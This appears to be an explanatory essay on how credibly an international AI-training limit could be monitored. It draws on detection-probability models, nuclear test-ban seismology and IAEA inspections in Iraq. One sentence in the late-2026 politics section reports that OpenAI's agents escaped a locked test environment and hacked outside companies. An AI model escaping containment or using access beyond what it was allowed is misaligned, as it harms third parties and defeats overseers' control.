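# Monitoring an International Limit on AI Training: How Credible Detection Has to Be

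## What a limit on AI training asks of its monitors

An international limit on AI training would be an agreement in which states promise not to develop AI systems with more than a set amount of computation, and let the others check that they comply. As of December 2026 no such agreement exists, though researchers have drafted several. More than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked the American government to help develop tools for slowing AI development, because they expect AI systems to take over much of the work of building better ones and think this is dangerous. Much of the dispute over whether a limit could work is about whether the other parties would notice a secret violation soon enough to respond, and whether a state that keeps its promise has good reason to think its rivals are keeping theirs.

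### Why proposals limit computation

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, or a new version of one, from data. The model starts as a very large set of numbers. The computer feeds examples through it, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP (arithmetic operations) and the speed of chips in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centres, performs about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP per second. Since chips differ, analysts often state computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same amount.

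A compute threshold is the level above which an agreement bans or monitors training. It can be a total number of FLOP or the size of a chip cluster, and draft agreements give figures for both. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed, about 10^15 FLOP per second each, perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Real runs get less out of the same chips, because chips spend part of their time waiting for one another. A thousand H100s could reach the same total in 1,000 days, so a cap on cluster size mainly slows a large run.

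Developers also need data and algorithms, and an agreement could in principle limit those. The reasons to limit computation instead are mostly practical. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are physical objects, which a state can control more easily than data or an idea for a better algorithm. Training the largest models of 2025 took tens of thousands of leading chips, hundreds of millions of dollars, and correspondingly large amounts of electricity and floor space. Few companies can make such chips, so monitors can start counting there.

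The amount of computation used in training also gives some indication of what the finished model can do. In 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, published a long study of verification. The study's *Summary* describes training compute as a "useful, though imperfect, proxy" for capability because the most capable systems tend to come from the largest training runs.

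Better algorithms get the same capability out of fewer FLOP, so a fixed threshold allows more capable models over time. Most chips that run a finished model for its users (inference) can also train a new one, so a monitor who finds chips still has to establish what they are being used for. A developer can also spread one training run over several separate groups of chips. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberate worst case, that such distributed training loses almost no efficiency and that algorithms improve quickly. On those assumptions, the rules have to cover small data centres too, and monitors have to work out whether training in different buildings at different times is for the same model.

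### Two audiences

States generally do not want to limit their own AI training unless their rivals are limited too. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. For example, each state might get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. In a single round, racing is the better choice either way, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Cooperation becomes possible when the game is repeated and each player can detect a defection and respond to it. The speed of the response matters a lot, because even an impatient player will cooperate if punishment follows quickly.

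An agreement relies on monitoring to collect evidence of what a party is doing, and on verification to judge from that evidence whether the party complies. Harack and colleagues, who use "verification" for both, expect it to find violations so that somebody can act on them, discourage violations by making a would-be cheat expect to be caught, and let a party that complies show the others that it does.

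The second of these is deterrence through detection, which is aimed at parties tempted to cheat. The third is assurance, which is aimed at parties that comply and wonder whether others do too. Monitoring can achieve either without the other. An intelligence service with a secret source in a rival's AI programme may fully reassure its own government, while the rival, unaware of the source, still expects to get away with cheating. Conversely, a state may comply because it fears the inspectors while its rival remains suspicious, because the rival sees only an absence of evidence, which a well-hidden project would also produce. The difficulty of proving a negative therefore affects assurance more than deterrence.

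Harack and colleagues plan for every government in an agreement to limit AI training to try to demonstrate compliance while looking for ways around the checks, and to cheat if it can get away with it.

### The cheat's sum

Suppose a state is considering a secret training run above the threshold. If nobody notices, it gains G compared with staying inside the limit. If the others catch it, it loses L, again compared with staying inside. Let p be the detection probability as the would-be cheat estimates it. The expected result of cheating is (1 − p)G − pL, and cheating does not pay when this comes to zero or less, which is to say when

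p ≥ G/(G + L).

With G = 1 and L = 9, a government will stay honest if it believes it has a 10% chance of being caught, but with G = 9 and L = 1 that figure rises to 90%. The satellites, inspectors and budgets could be identical in both cases, so there is no single answer to how good detection has to be. The formula also assumes a government that cares only about the average outcome. A cautious government would stay honest at a lower p, and one that thinks it is losing the race might cheat even at a higher one.

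Because p is the cheat's belief, the true quality of the monitoring affects the cheat's calculation only through what the cheat knows or guesses about it. If monitors would find a hidden data centre nine times out of ten, but the cheat thinks they would find it one time in ten, the cheat acts on the lower figure.

L depends partly on when the others discover the cheating. In the second case, G = 9 and L = 1 could describe a cheat that finishes its model, keeps the whole advantage, worth 9, and then suffers a penalty of 10 when the others find out. If the others instead find out halfway and stop the run, the cheat loses the advantage but still suffers the penalty, so L rises from 1 to 10 and the required p drops from 90% to 9/19, about 47%. This is why writers on arms control ask for timely detection, meaning detection early enough for the others to respond before the violator benefits. RAND,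 the American policy institute, has modeled how time affects the choices of two rivals who may cheat in secret.

The response to cheating matters as much. If discovery is still late and the penalty is cut from 10 to 8, the cheater comes out 1 ahead even after being caught, so even certain detection would not deter it. Harack and colleagues focus on verification but acknowledge that an agreement also needs enforcement.

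False alarms raise the required probability of detection. Suppose the monitors wrongly report a violation with probability f, and the other states punish the innocent state exactly as they would a guilty one. An honest state then expects to lose fL, and the condition becomes p ≥ (G + fL)/(G + L). In the easy case, with G = 1 and L = 9, a 5% chance of a false alarm raises the required p from 10% to 14.5%. That increase is modest, but it grows with the penalty, which makes harsh punishment a poor match for unreliable evidence.

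### The honest party's sum

A similar calculation applies to the state that complies. Let B be what it gains by staying in the agreement while its rival complies, and C what it loses by staying while its rival cheats, both compared with leaving. If it puts the chance of secret cheating at q, staying makes sense when q is at most B/(B + C). With B = 1 and C = 9, that limit is 10%.

When monitors look for violations and find none, q falls, and it falls further the more likely they were to have found one. Suppose a state starts with a 30% suspicion that its rival is cheating. If it thinks the monitors would catch half of all violations, a clean report lowers its suspicion to about 18%, and it leaves the agreement. If it thinks they would catch three quarters, a clean report lowers its suspicion to just under 10%, and it stays. In the easy case above, a 10% chance of discovery was enough to deter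 cheating. Monitoring at that level would fall far short of assuring an honest state, unless that state also knew that its rival had been deterred, which would require knowing the rival's G, L and p. These figures are illustrative, but the gap between what deterrence and assurance require exists whenever the honest state has much to lose and reasons for suspicion.

Past treaties roughly fit this pattern. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, and Harack and colleagues attribute this partly to the great powers' view that secret violations were unlikely to threaten their security seriously. In the terms used here, C was small. Negotiators took decades to solve verification for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and states held back until they had. AI may have high strategic value, and Harack and colleagues expect governments to demand correspondingly strong evidence.

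*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) answers sceptics who argue that the United States has no choice but to race, because it could slow its own companies but could not make sure that China was doing the same. The sceptics say that governments would reject monitoring devices that leaked their secrets, and that devices that protect secrets are not yet robust against a state that fakes its workloads or extracts keys from the hardware. Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, reply that human inspectors would be enough. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Trade secrets would leak, but Choussat and Khoja think this already happens through spies, hackers and departing employees.

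This argument is plausible for laboratories that inspectors can enter, though nobody has tried the arrangement. It is weaker for projects at sites inspectors do not know about. To find those, Choussat and Khoja rely on chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity use, which they think would suffice because the chip industry is so concentrated. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. The disagreement is partly about politics. Harack and colleagues design for governments that use AI in military and intelligence work and refuse to expose it, whereas Choussat and Khoja expect that governments would let inspectors in if they were frightened enough.

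### The political position in late 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed it too, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.

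The letter asks for the means to slow down but does not specify what would slow. In August the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, objected that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many different policies. It still backed work on verification: a fully verifiable data centre, better tools for American intelligence agencies to monitor foreign computing power, and talks with China to prepare verification measures.

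Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the letter's phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His plan begins with outside evaluators who have employee-like access to each company, moves on to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments, "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a full stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. The head of a company that wants to slow down thus shares the honest party's worry. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model to train its successors,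 Anthropic would delay training its own next model by at least six weeks, and the United States would tighten its controls on chip exports to China. These measures limit the pace of development and the part AI systems play in building their successors. A monitor would need different evidence to verify a cap on total computation.

The American government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment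 in the United States, points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls, and that the word "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly.

The United States and China have agreed to even less. After President Xi's state visit in September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, but no limit on training. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has the same two items. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead over China at a year or more and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, said he was "not looking to open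 it up". A government that believes it is that far ahead has an obvious reason to see foreign inspectors as a disadvantage.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). No binding agreement between the two countries limits AI training.

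## The nuclear test ban: who decides how much detection is enough

Governments have argued about how good detection must be since the 1950s, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. By early 1963 the dispute had narrowed, at least in public, to how many times a year foreign teams could visit the scene of a suspicious tremor on Soviet soil. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections, and President Kennedy's government wanted seven. Neither gave way, and the treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal.

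### Why a tremor left doubt

Distant seismometers record underground explosions, but they also record earthquakes. Monitors therefore have to detect a tremor and then work out what caused it, which is harder when the signal is weak.

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests. They concluded that 160 to 170 stations on land and ten ships, with on-site inspections, could detect and identify explosions down to between one and five kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.) The agreement did not last. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, a history of the negotiations, the American delegation soon reported that new test data had roughly doubled the size at which seismologists could tell an explosion from an earthquake. It then reported that a cheating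 country could muffle a test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity.

A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock and sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavity, the blast spreads out before it reaches the wall and causes only a weak tremor. American scientists calculated that this "decoupling" could shrink the signal a hundredfold or more. The cavity needs a radius of at least 25 metres times the cube root of the yield in kilotons, or about 65,000 cubic metres of space per kiloton. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, which argues for ratifying the later ban on all tests, only one nuclear test has ever been fully decoupled. In 1966 the United States exploded 0.38 kilotons in a Mississippi salt cavity and reduced the signal by a factor of 70. Ten years later the Soviet Union exploded 9 kilotons in a cavity too small for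 full decoupling and reduced the signal by a factor of 12. Both countries used cavities left by earlier, larger nuclear explosions.

In 1963, then, the doubt was real but nobody could say how large it was.

### Three or seven

The United States repeatedly lowered the number of yearly inspections it asked for. Criteria proposed in 1960 would have led to about 20 a year, and the draft treaty of 1961 asked for 12 to 20. In late 1962 the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, mentioned eight to ten in private conversations without an interpreter. The Soviet side thought he had said two to four, and Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) corrected the mistake. The United States then lowered its demand to seven. A newspaper report of April 1963, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described a new Western offer believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, or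 slightly more than four a year.

Better seismology may explain some of this fall, since the United States had started a large research programme on it. Domestic politics explains at least as much. Some participants thought five inspections was the obvious compromise, but neither leader felt secure enough to propose it. Kennedy worried about the military, the weapons laboratories and Congress. Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his credit with his colleagues by offering three. He also told Kennedy that he thought inspections unnecessary and had offered two or three only to get an agreement. In July 1963 he withdrew the offer, saying the West would use inspections for spying.

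A calculation shows why science could not have settled the matter. Suppose that 20 suspicious tremors occur in a year, that one is a secret test, and that inspectors choose which to visit at random and always recognise a test when they reach it. Three inspections would have a 15% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 35% chance. Under the condition p ≥ G/(G + L), three inspections deter a government only if it would lose at least about six times as much if caught as it would gain if successful. With seven, losing about twice as much is enough. Seismologists could improve the estimate of 20, but they could not determine how much Soviet leaders thought they would gain from a secret test or lose if caught.

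The calculation also leaves out the host's power to refuse. By the late 1970s, when President Carter reopened the talks, American officials had concluded that they had exaggerated the value of compulsory inspections, because a state that had tested would never let the inspectors in. They instead accepted a system in which inspections would be requested and an unexplained refusal would count as evidence.

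### "Adequate" and "effective"

In the 1970s, American officials described a treaty to the Senate as "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the risk. Officials under President Reagan thought this standard too weak. As Woolf (2011) explains in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for Congress, they believed that the Soviet Union would break provisions even where it gained nothing militarily, and that leaving such violations unanswered was politically damaging. Their standard of "effective" verification also covered those violations.

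The two standards were much the same in practice. Paul Nitze, an adviser and negotiator for Reagan, defined effective verification when the Senate considered the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Under his definition, if the other side exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States had to detect it early enough to respond effectively and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". This is timely detection plus a requirement that a usable response exists. When the Senate considered START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition and added that monitors should also notice patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

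American intelligence agencies use a statistical standard in which high confidence means detecting 90% of violations, medium confidence 50% and low confidence 10%, whatever the violations' military importance. A monitoring system that misses half of all very small explosions earns only medium confidence at that size, but it still meets Nitze's test if the cheat learns nothing useful from them. A system that detects 90% of violations earns high confidence but fails Nitze's test if it detects them a year too late.

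### The uses of doubt

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton, argues that instruments limit the plausible range of answers but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to accept (summarised in Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Opponents and supporters of a ban faced the same uncertainty. Opponents chose the assumptions about rock, digging and containment that most favoured a cheating state, and treated any remaining possibility of undetected cheating as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to muffle a blast by decoupling and what a state risked if caught.

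Gallagher also argues, in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, that supporters made a tactical mistake by presenting treaties as purely technical questions. This framing appeals to them because ratification needs votes from both parties, but in Gallagher's view it hides how opponents use technical claims nobody can disprove to justify objections they hold for other reasons. Such motives are hard to prove, though the archives contain some good examples. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Kennedy considered a British plan in 1962 partly because he was fairly sure that Moscow would reject its inspections and take the blame. *The politics of verification*, a study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with multiple warheads. His chief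 negotiator thought Nixon must have known that the Soviets were unlikely to accept.

At least some of the worries were justified. The Soviets had reason to fear spying, since the information that shows compliance can also help an enemy aim its missiles. The cavity problem was also physically real.

In a 1974 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union avoided most of the difficulty by agreeing to ban only underground tests above 150 kilotons. Because the strength of an explosion's signal depends on the surrounding rock, they agreed to exchange geological data and the results of calibration explosions. They also agreed not to count "one or two slight unintended breaches per year" as violations. Even so, the Reagan administration later argued that the Soviet Union appeared to be testing above the limit. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article that shares its title with the Stockholm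 study, accuses opponents of a test ban of misrepresenting the uncertainty in American measurements as a fatal flaw in seismic monitoring.

### The comprehensive treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its technical groundwork was much firmer than that of 1958. The international Group of Scientific Experts began work well before governments were ready to agree on a ban, and spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators then built into the treaty's monitoring system.

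The network will have 337 facilities, of which 307 were certified and operating in February 2026. They monitor vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and they sample the air for radioactive material. The negotiators designed the network to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere, provided nobody tried to hide them. The treaty's organisation, CTBTO (2026), now puts the threshold at about half a kiloton, or 500 tonnes. In 2002 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences put the threshold at 100 tonnes for hard rock in Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America.

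The test ban's monitoring network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The first, in 2006, had a yield of only about 0.6 kilotons. Thirty-one seismic stations recorded it, 22 of them part of the network, and radioactive traces reached a station in Canada more than 7,000 kilometres away. These detections are good evidence of what the instruments can do, but weaker evidence that the network would catch a country trying to hide a test, because North Korea announced its tests.

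The 2002 panel concluded that a cheating state could not confidently hide a test of more than one or two kilotons, even in a cavity. The Arms Control Association lists six things such a state has to get right, including controlling the yield, hiding the excavated rock and trapping the radioactive gas. If each has an independent 90% chance of success, all six succeed 53% of the time, and three tests in a row escape notice only 15% of the time. The 90% is an assumption, and a state that is good at one of these tasks is probably good at the others, so an experienced state's odds may be better. But experienced states have the least to learn from tiny tests. In 1995, a panel of scientists who advise the American government found that half-kiloton tests would bring only minimal gains in designing a new weapon.

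In October 1999 the Senate nevertheless rejected the treaty, after hurried hearings and three days of debate. The physicist Sidney Drell testified that monitors could detect any testing that might undercut American security in time for "prompt and effective counteraction". Paul Robinson, the director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, replied in effect that other states could test up to the limit of detection while the United States tested nothing, and called this an "intolerable disadvantage". The two men could have agreed on what monitors could detect and still disagreed on whether it was enough. The Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, was wrong about the physics when he claimed that a country could hide a 70-kiloton test in a cavity, which would have to be about 200 metres across. Verification was only part of the debate. Senators doubted that American warheads would stay reliable without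 tests, and Gallagher thinks that some Republicans voted against the treaty because it was a Democratic president's, and others because they opposed any limit on American testing.

The gap below 500 tonnes has since led to a dispute. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret, decoupled test on 22 June 2020. An American official cited a magnitude 2.75 signal from a station in Kazakhstan and said it was very unlikely to be anything but an explosion. China denied the accusation. The CTBTO said its network had recorded two tiny events 12 seconds apart, but they were far too small for it to judge the cause from those data alone. In September the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise a muffled test (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). An on-site inspection might have helped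 to settle the dispute, but the treaty allows inspections only once it enters into force, and nine states whose ratification it requires, including China and the United States, have not ratified it.

### What a training limit would have to specify

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, asks the corresponding questions about a compute threshold: how large an undeclared training run must monitors be able to find, with what probability, and how soon? Daley also expects closer inspection of AI to expose more secrets.

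Negotiators could set the size limit at a level monitors can detect, as the 1974 treaty did, with some allowance for accidental overshoot. They could also define the limit by something monitors measure directly. An American draft of 1960 did this by using seismic magnitude, which avoided arguments about yield. For AI, that would favour a limit on cluster size over one on total FLOP, which monitors have to infer from the number of chips and how long they ran. Negotiators would still have to decide which violations matter. Weapons scientists could draw on decades of tests to judge the value of a half-kiloton explosion. Nobody has a comparable record for judging a training run at twice the threshold, and better algorithms keep changing what such a run can achieve.

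A detection probability means little until the parties say what it covers. A 35% chance of catching each secret training run may be enough against a project that needs several runs, but far too low against a project that needs a single run.

A nuclear explosion is over before anyone can detect it, so monitors can deny its benefit only if the cheat needs more tests. A training run lasts for weeks or months, and monitors who find it partway through can stop it before there is a finished model to copy. Suppose an agreement requires them to find any secret run of 10^26 FLOP within 60 days. Ten thousand H100s at full speed need about 116 days, so detection on day 60 would come roughly halfway through the run. A hundred thousand H100s need less than 12 days, so detection on day 60 would come about seven weeks after the model was finished. Larger clusters would need shorter deadlines, unless monitors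 could find those clusters before training started.

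## Iraq: inspectors who missed a programme, and inspectors who were not believed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Because its staff must plan inspections every year, they use fixed numbers to decide how much detection is enough, rather than leaving the question to a Senate debate. Iraq exposed the limits of this system twice. Before 1991 it passed the agency's inspections while secretly working on a bomb. In 2002 and 2003 inspectors found no active weapons programmes, but the United States still invaded.

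### The IAEA's numbers

The agency starts with the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. IAEA (2022), the current edition of the agency's glossary, lists it as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium, which is uranium with at least 20% of that isotope.

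Deadlines for detection come from the "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb if it had already prepared everything else. The glossary gives 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, one to three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for uranium enriched to less than 20%. In the 2001 edition, the IAEA used these times to set detection goals of one month for fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The agency now sets its targets state by state, but the conversion times are the same. Even with the one-month goal, a state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have the parts ready before the next one, although it would still have to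 assemble the bomb.

Inspectors rarely measure everything, so the agency also chooses a detection probability, usually 20%, 50% or 90%. It then works out how many items to check:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)).

N is the number of items in the store, β is the chance of missing a theft that the agency accepts, and D is the number of items a state would have to empty to obtain one significant quantity. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, so a state that wants 8 kg has to empty four. Inspectors need to check 44 cans for a 90% chance of finding an empty one, 16 for a 50% chance, and 6 for a 20% chance. The state could instead take 80 grams from every can. Every can would then be short, but only by 4%, so inspectors would need precise measurements to notice.

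Measurement error matters even more in plants that handle powder or liquid, where the recorded and measured stock never quite agree. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 8 kg and the agency accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm, which its glossary gives as typical. The alarm must then be set at about 19 kg, and a real loss of 8 kg triggers it only 9% of the time. Accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm raises this to only 26%, whereas cutting the standard deviation to 2 kg raises it to 95% with the chance of a false alarm still at 1%.

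The IAEA calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" in its glossary and expects only that it grows with the ability to detect. A 20% chance of detection deters a government only if the government would lose at least four times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, and the agency has little control over either amount.

### The programme that inspectors missed

All these calculations assume that inspectors know where the material is. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein gave the nuclear programme more money and hid it. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, he told his scientists to avoid sensitive foreign help because it might alert intelligence agencies. They tried several ways of enriching uranium, and in January 1986 they separated its isotopes electromagnetically.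 In 1987 a group at Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research centre, began work on the bomb. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil ordered a crash effort to build a bomb within six months.

The IAEA monitored Iraq's declared reactors throughout the 1980s. In principle, its agreements with states covered all their nuclear material, declared or not, and allowed special inspections at other sites. But on routine inspections, its staff could enter only the "strategic points" agreed for each plant. Checking 90 cans out of 100 instead of 44 would not have revealed an enrichment plant that no inspector visited. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later led the agency, described it as "a beat cop with a blindfold". National intelligence services did little better. Israel first heard of the secret enrichment work in 1989, and the United States was surprised after the war by how extensive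 it was.

The discovery followed Iraq's defeat in 1991. The United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with missiles with a range of more than 150 km, and to let inspectors verify this. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new body, UNSCOM, handled the rest. Inspectors collected documents, sometimes after standoffs with Iraqi officials. When they produced evidence, Iraq admitted to a planned centrifuge plant at Al-Furat and a weapons research site at Al-Atheer, but it concealed other things. At Rashdiya, its centrifuge laboratory, workers stripped the building, removed the topsoil and built an exact replica with no detectable traces of enriched uranium. Inspectors learned about the crash programme only in August 1995, when Kamil fled to Jordan and told them.

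Inspectors thus learned most of the story only because Iraq had lost a war, they had unusually wide powers, and Saddam Hussein's family had quarrelled. Two historians of the programme, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer and Gudrun Harrer, think Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons in the 1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It could do part of this under existing agreements, for instance by testing for traces of nuclear material at places its inspectors could already enter. It needed new powers for the rest, and in 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol that states can adopt on top of their existing agreements.

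A state that adopts the Additional Protocol has to declare much more, including its uranium mines, its research on producing nuclear fuel, and its exports of certain specialised equipment. Inspectors may visit places on nuclear sites to make sure there is no undeclared material, and other locations to settle a question or inconsistency in the state's declarations. Trade records and follow-up visits can now reveal a centrifuge workshop that holds no uranium, which would have been hard for inspectors to reach under the old rules.

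The protocol does not allow inspectors to search wherever they like. The IAEA may not "mechanistically or systematically" verify everything a state declares. If a state cannot let inspectors into a particular place, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way, perhaps by letting them visit an adjacent site. The state may also ask for "managed access", which limits what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons. These limits must still allow inspectors to do their job.

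If the agency finds no sign of undeclared material or activities in a state with the protocol, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, and may then check the state's declared plants less often. It first drew this conclusion in 1999, and it does not attach a probability to it. The IAEA can calculate the chance of noticing four empty cans in a known store, but it has no comparable figure for a building it does not know about. Monitors of a training limit would have the same problem with undeclared data centres.

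### Disarmament that Iraq could not prove

In 1991 Saddam secretly destroyed most of the weapons that inspectors had not found, along with many of the records that could have proved their destruction. He hoped inspections would end quickly if nothing contradicted Iraq's false declarations. The destruction left Iraq without much of the evidence it needed, because, as the Arms Control Association points out, the Security Council's terms placed the burden of proof on Iraq.

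Kamil's defection made things worse. Iraq responded by leading inspectors to boxes of documents on a chicken farm that Kamil owned. The CIA concluded in 2004 that this had been a genuine attempt to disclose its weapons programmes, and that major concealment had ended in 1995. At the time, the documents revealed biological weapons work that the UN had not suspected, and Western governments took them as evidence of how well Iraq could hide things. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998. Inspectors left that December, shortly before American and British air strikes, and stayed out for almost four years.

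By 2002 the IAEA's earlier failure had become an argument against sending inspectors back to Iraq. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, warned that imperfect inspections would create "a false sense of security", as they had before 1990. It added that Hans Blix, who would lead the new UN inspectors, had been in charge of the IAEA at the time. But the Arms Control Association thought UNSCOM's record showed that inspectors could establish Iraq's disarmament with high confidence, though perhaps with less certainty than an occupying army could.

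Inspectors returned in November 2002. Blix recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and provide people to interview. The inspectors' main discovery was that two types of missile exceeded the permitted range by about 30 km. The United States invaded in March 2003. Its own search team, the Iraq Survey Group, later concluded that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

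The inspectors were right that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors who could detect nothing would have reported the same. They gave better evidence of their skill when they noticed that a missile flew 30 km beyond its permitted range. UNSCOM's record from the 1990s is mixed. It helped dismantle most of Iraq's weapons industry but did not learn of some important work until Kamil defected.

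Washington had reasons besides stubbornness for disbelieving the inspectors. Suppose a government is 90% sure that a rival has a secret programme. If it thinks inspectors would detect the programme a third of the time, a clean report lowers its suspicion only to 86%. If it thinks they would detect it nine times in ten, a clean report still leaves it 47% sure. For its suspicion to fall below 10%, it has to believe that inspectors would miss only about one programme in a hundred. American intelligence agencies were so impressed by Iraq's skill at concealment that a lack of direct evidence barely affected their judgement, which rested almost entirely on presumption.

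Greater trust in the inspections probably would not have prevented the war. President Bush said publicly in April 2002, seven months before inspectors returned, that he had made up his mind that Saddam had to go. In March 2003 he said privately that American troops would go in even if Saddam left the country. *Sanctions with Inspectors* concludes that nothing Iraq could have done would have averted the invasion. But disbelief in the inspectors made it much easier to argue publicly for war.

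### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) offers a general theory that explains why Iraq obstructed inspectors when it had so little left to hide. Arms races are expensive, and a state can in principle prove that it is not arming by letting its rival inspect it. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control agreements are nevertheless rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also reveal information that would help the rival in a conflict.

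Their model has one state that may arm and another that may inspect it. In each round, the inspecting state either takes costly action, such as war or an arms build-up, or offers a division of what is in dispute. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to try to arm in secret. If it succeeds, everybody finds out, and it can demand more. If it fails, the inspecting state may still detect the attempt, and is more likely to if it has inspectors in the country. Under an agreement, the state that could arm gets better offers for not doing so, and loses them once the inspecting state learns that it has cheated.

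In an invented example, a state gives up 1 unit of value to attempt to arm, has a 5% chance of success each round, gains 60 if it succeeds, and loses 10 in benefits if it is found out. Its expected gain from cheating for one round is 0.05 × 60 − 1 = 2. Its expected loss is 10 × (0.05 + 0.95τ), where τ is the chance that the inspecting state notices a failed attempt. The state stays honest if τ is at least about 16%. If the chance of success per round doubles to 10%, τ has to be at least 44%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement, and it rises with how fast a state can arm and how much advantage the weapons bring.

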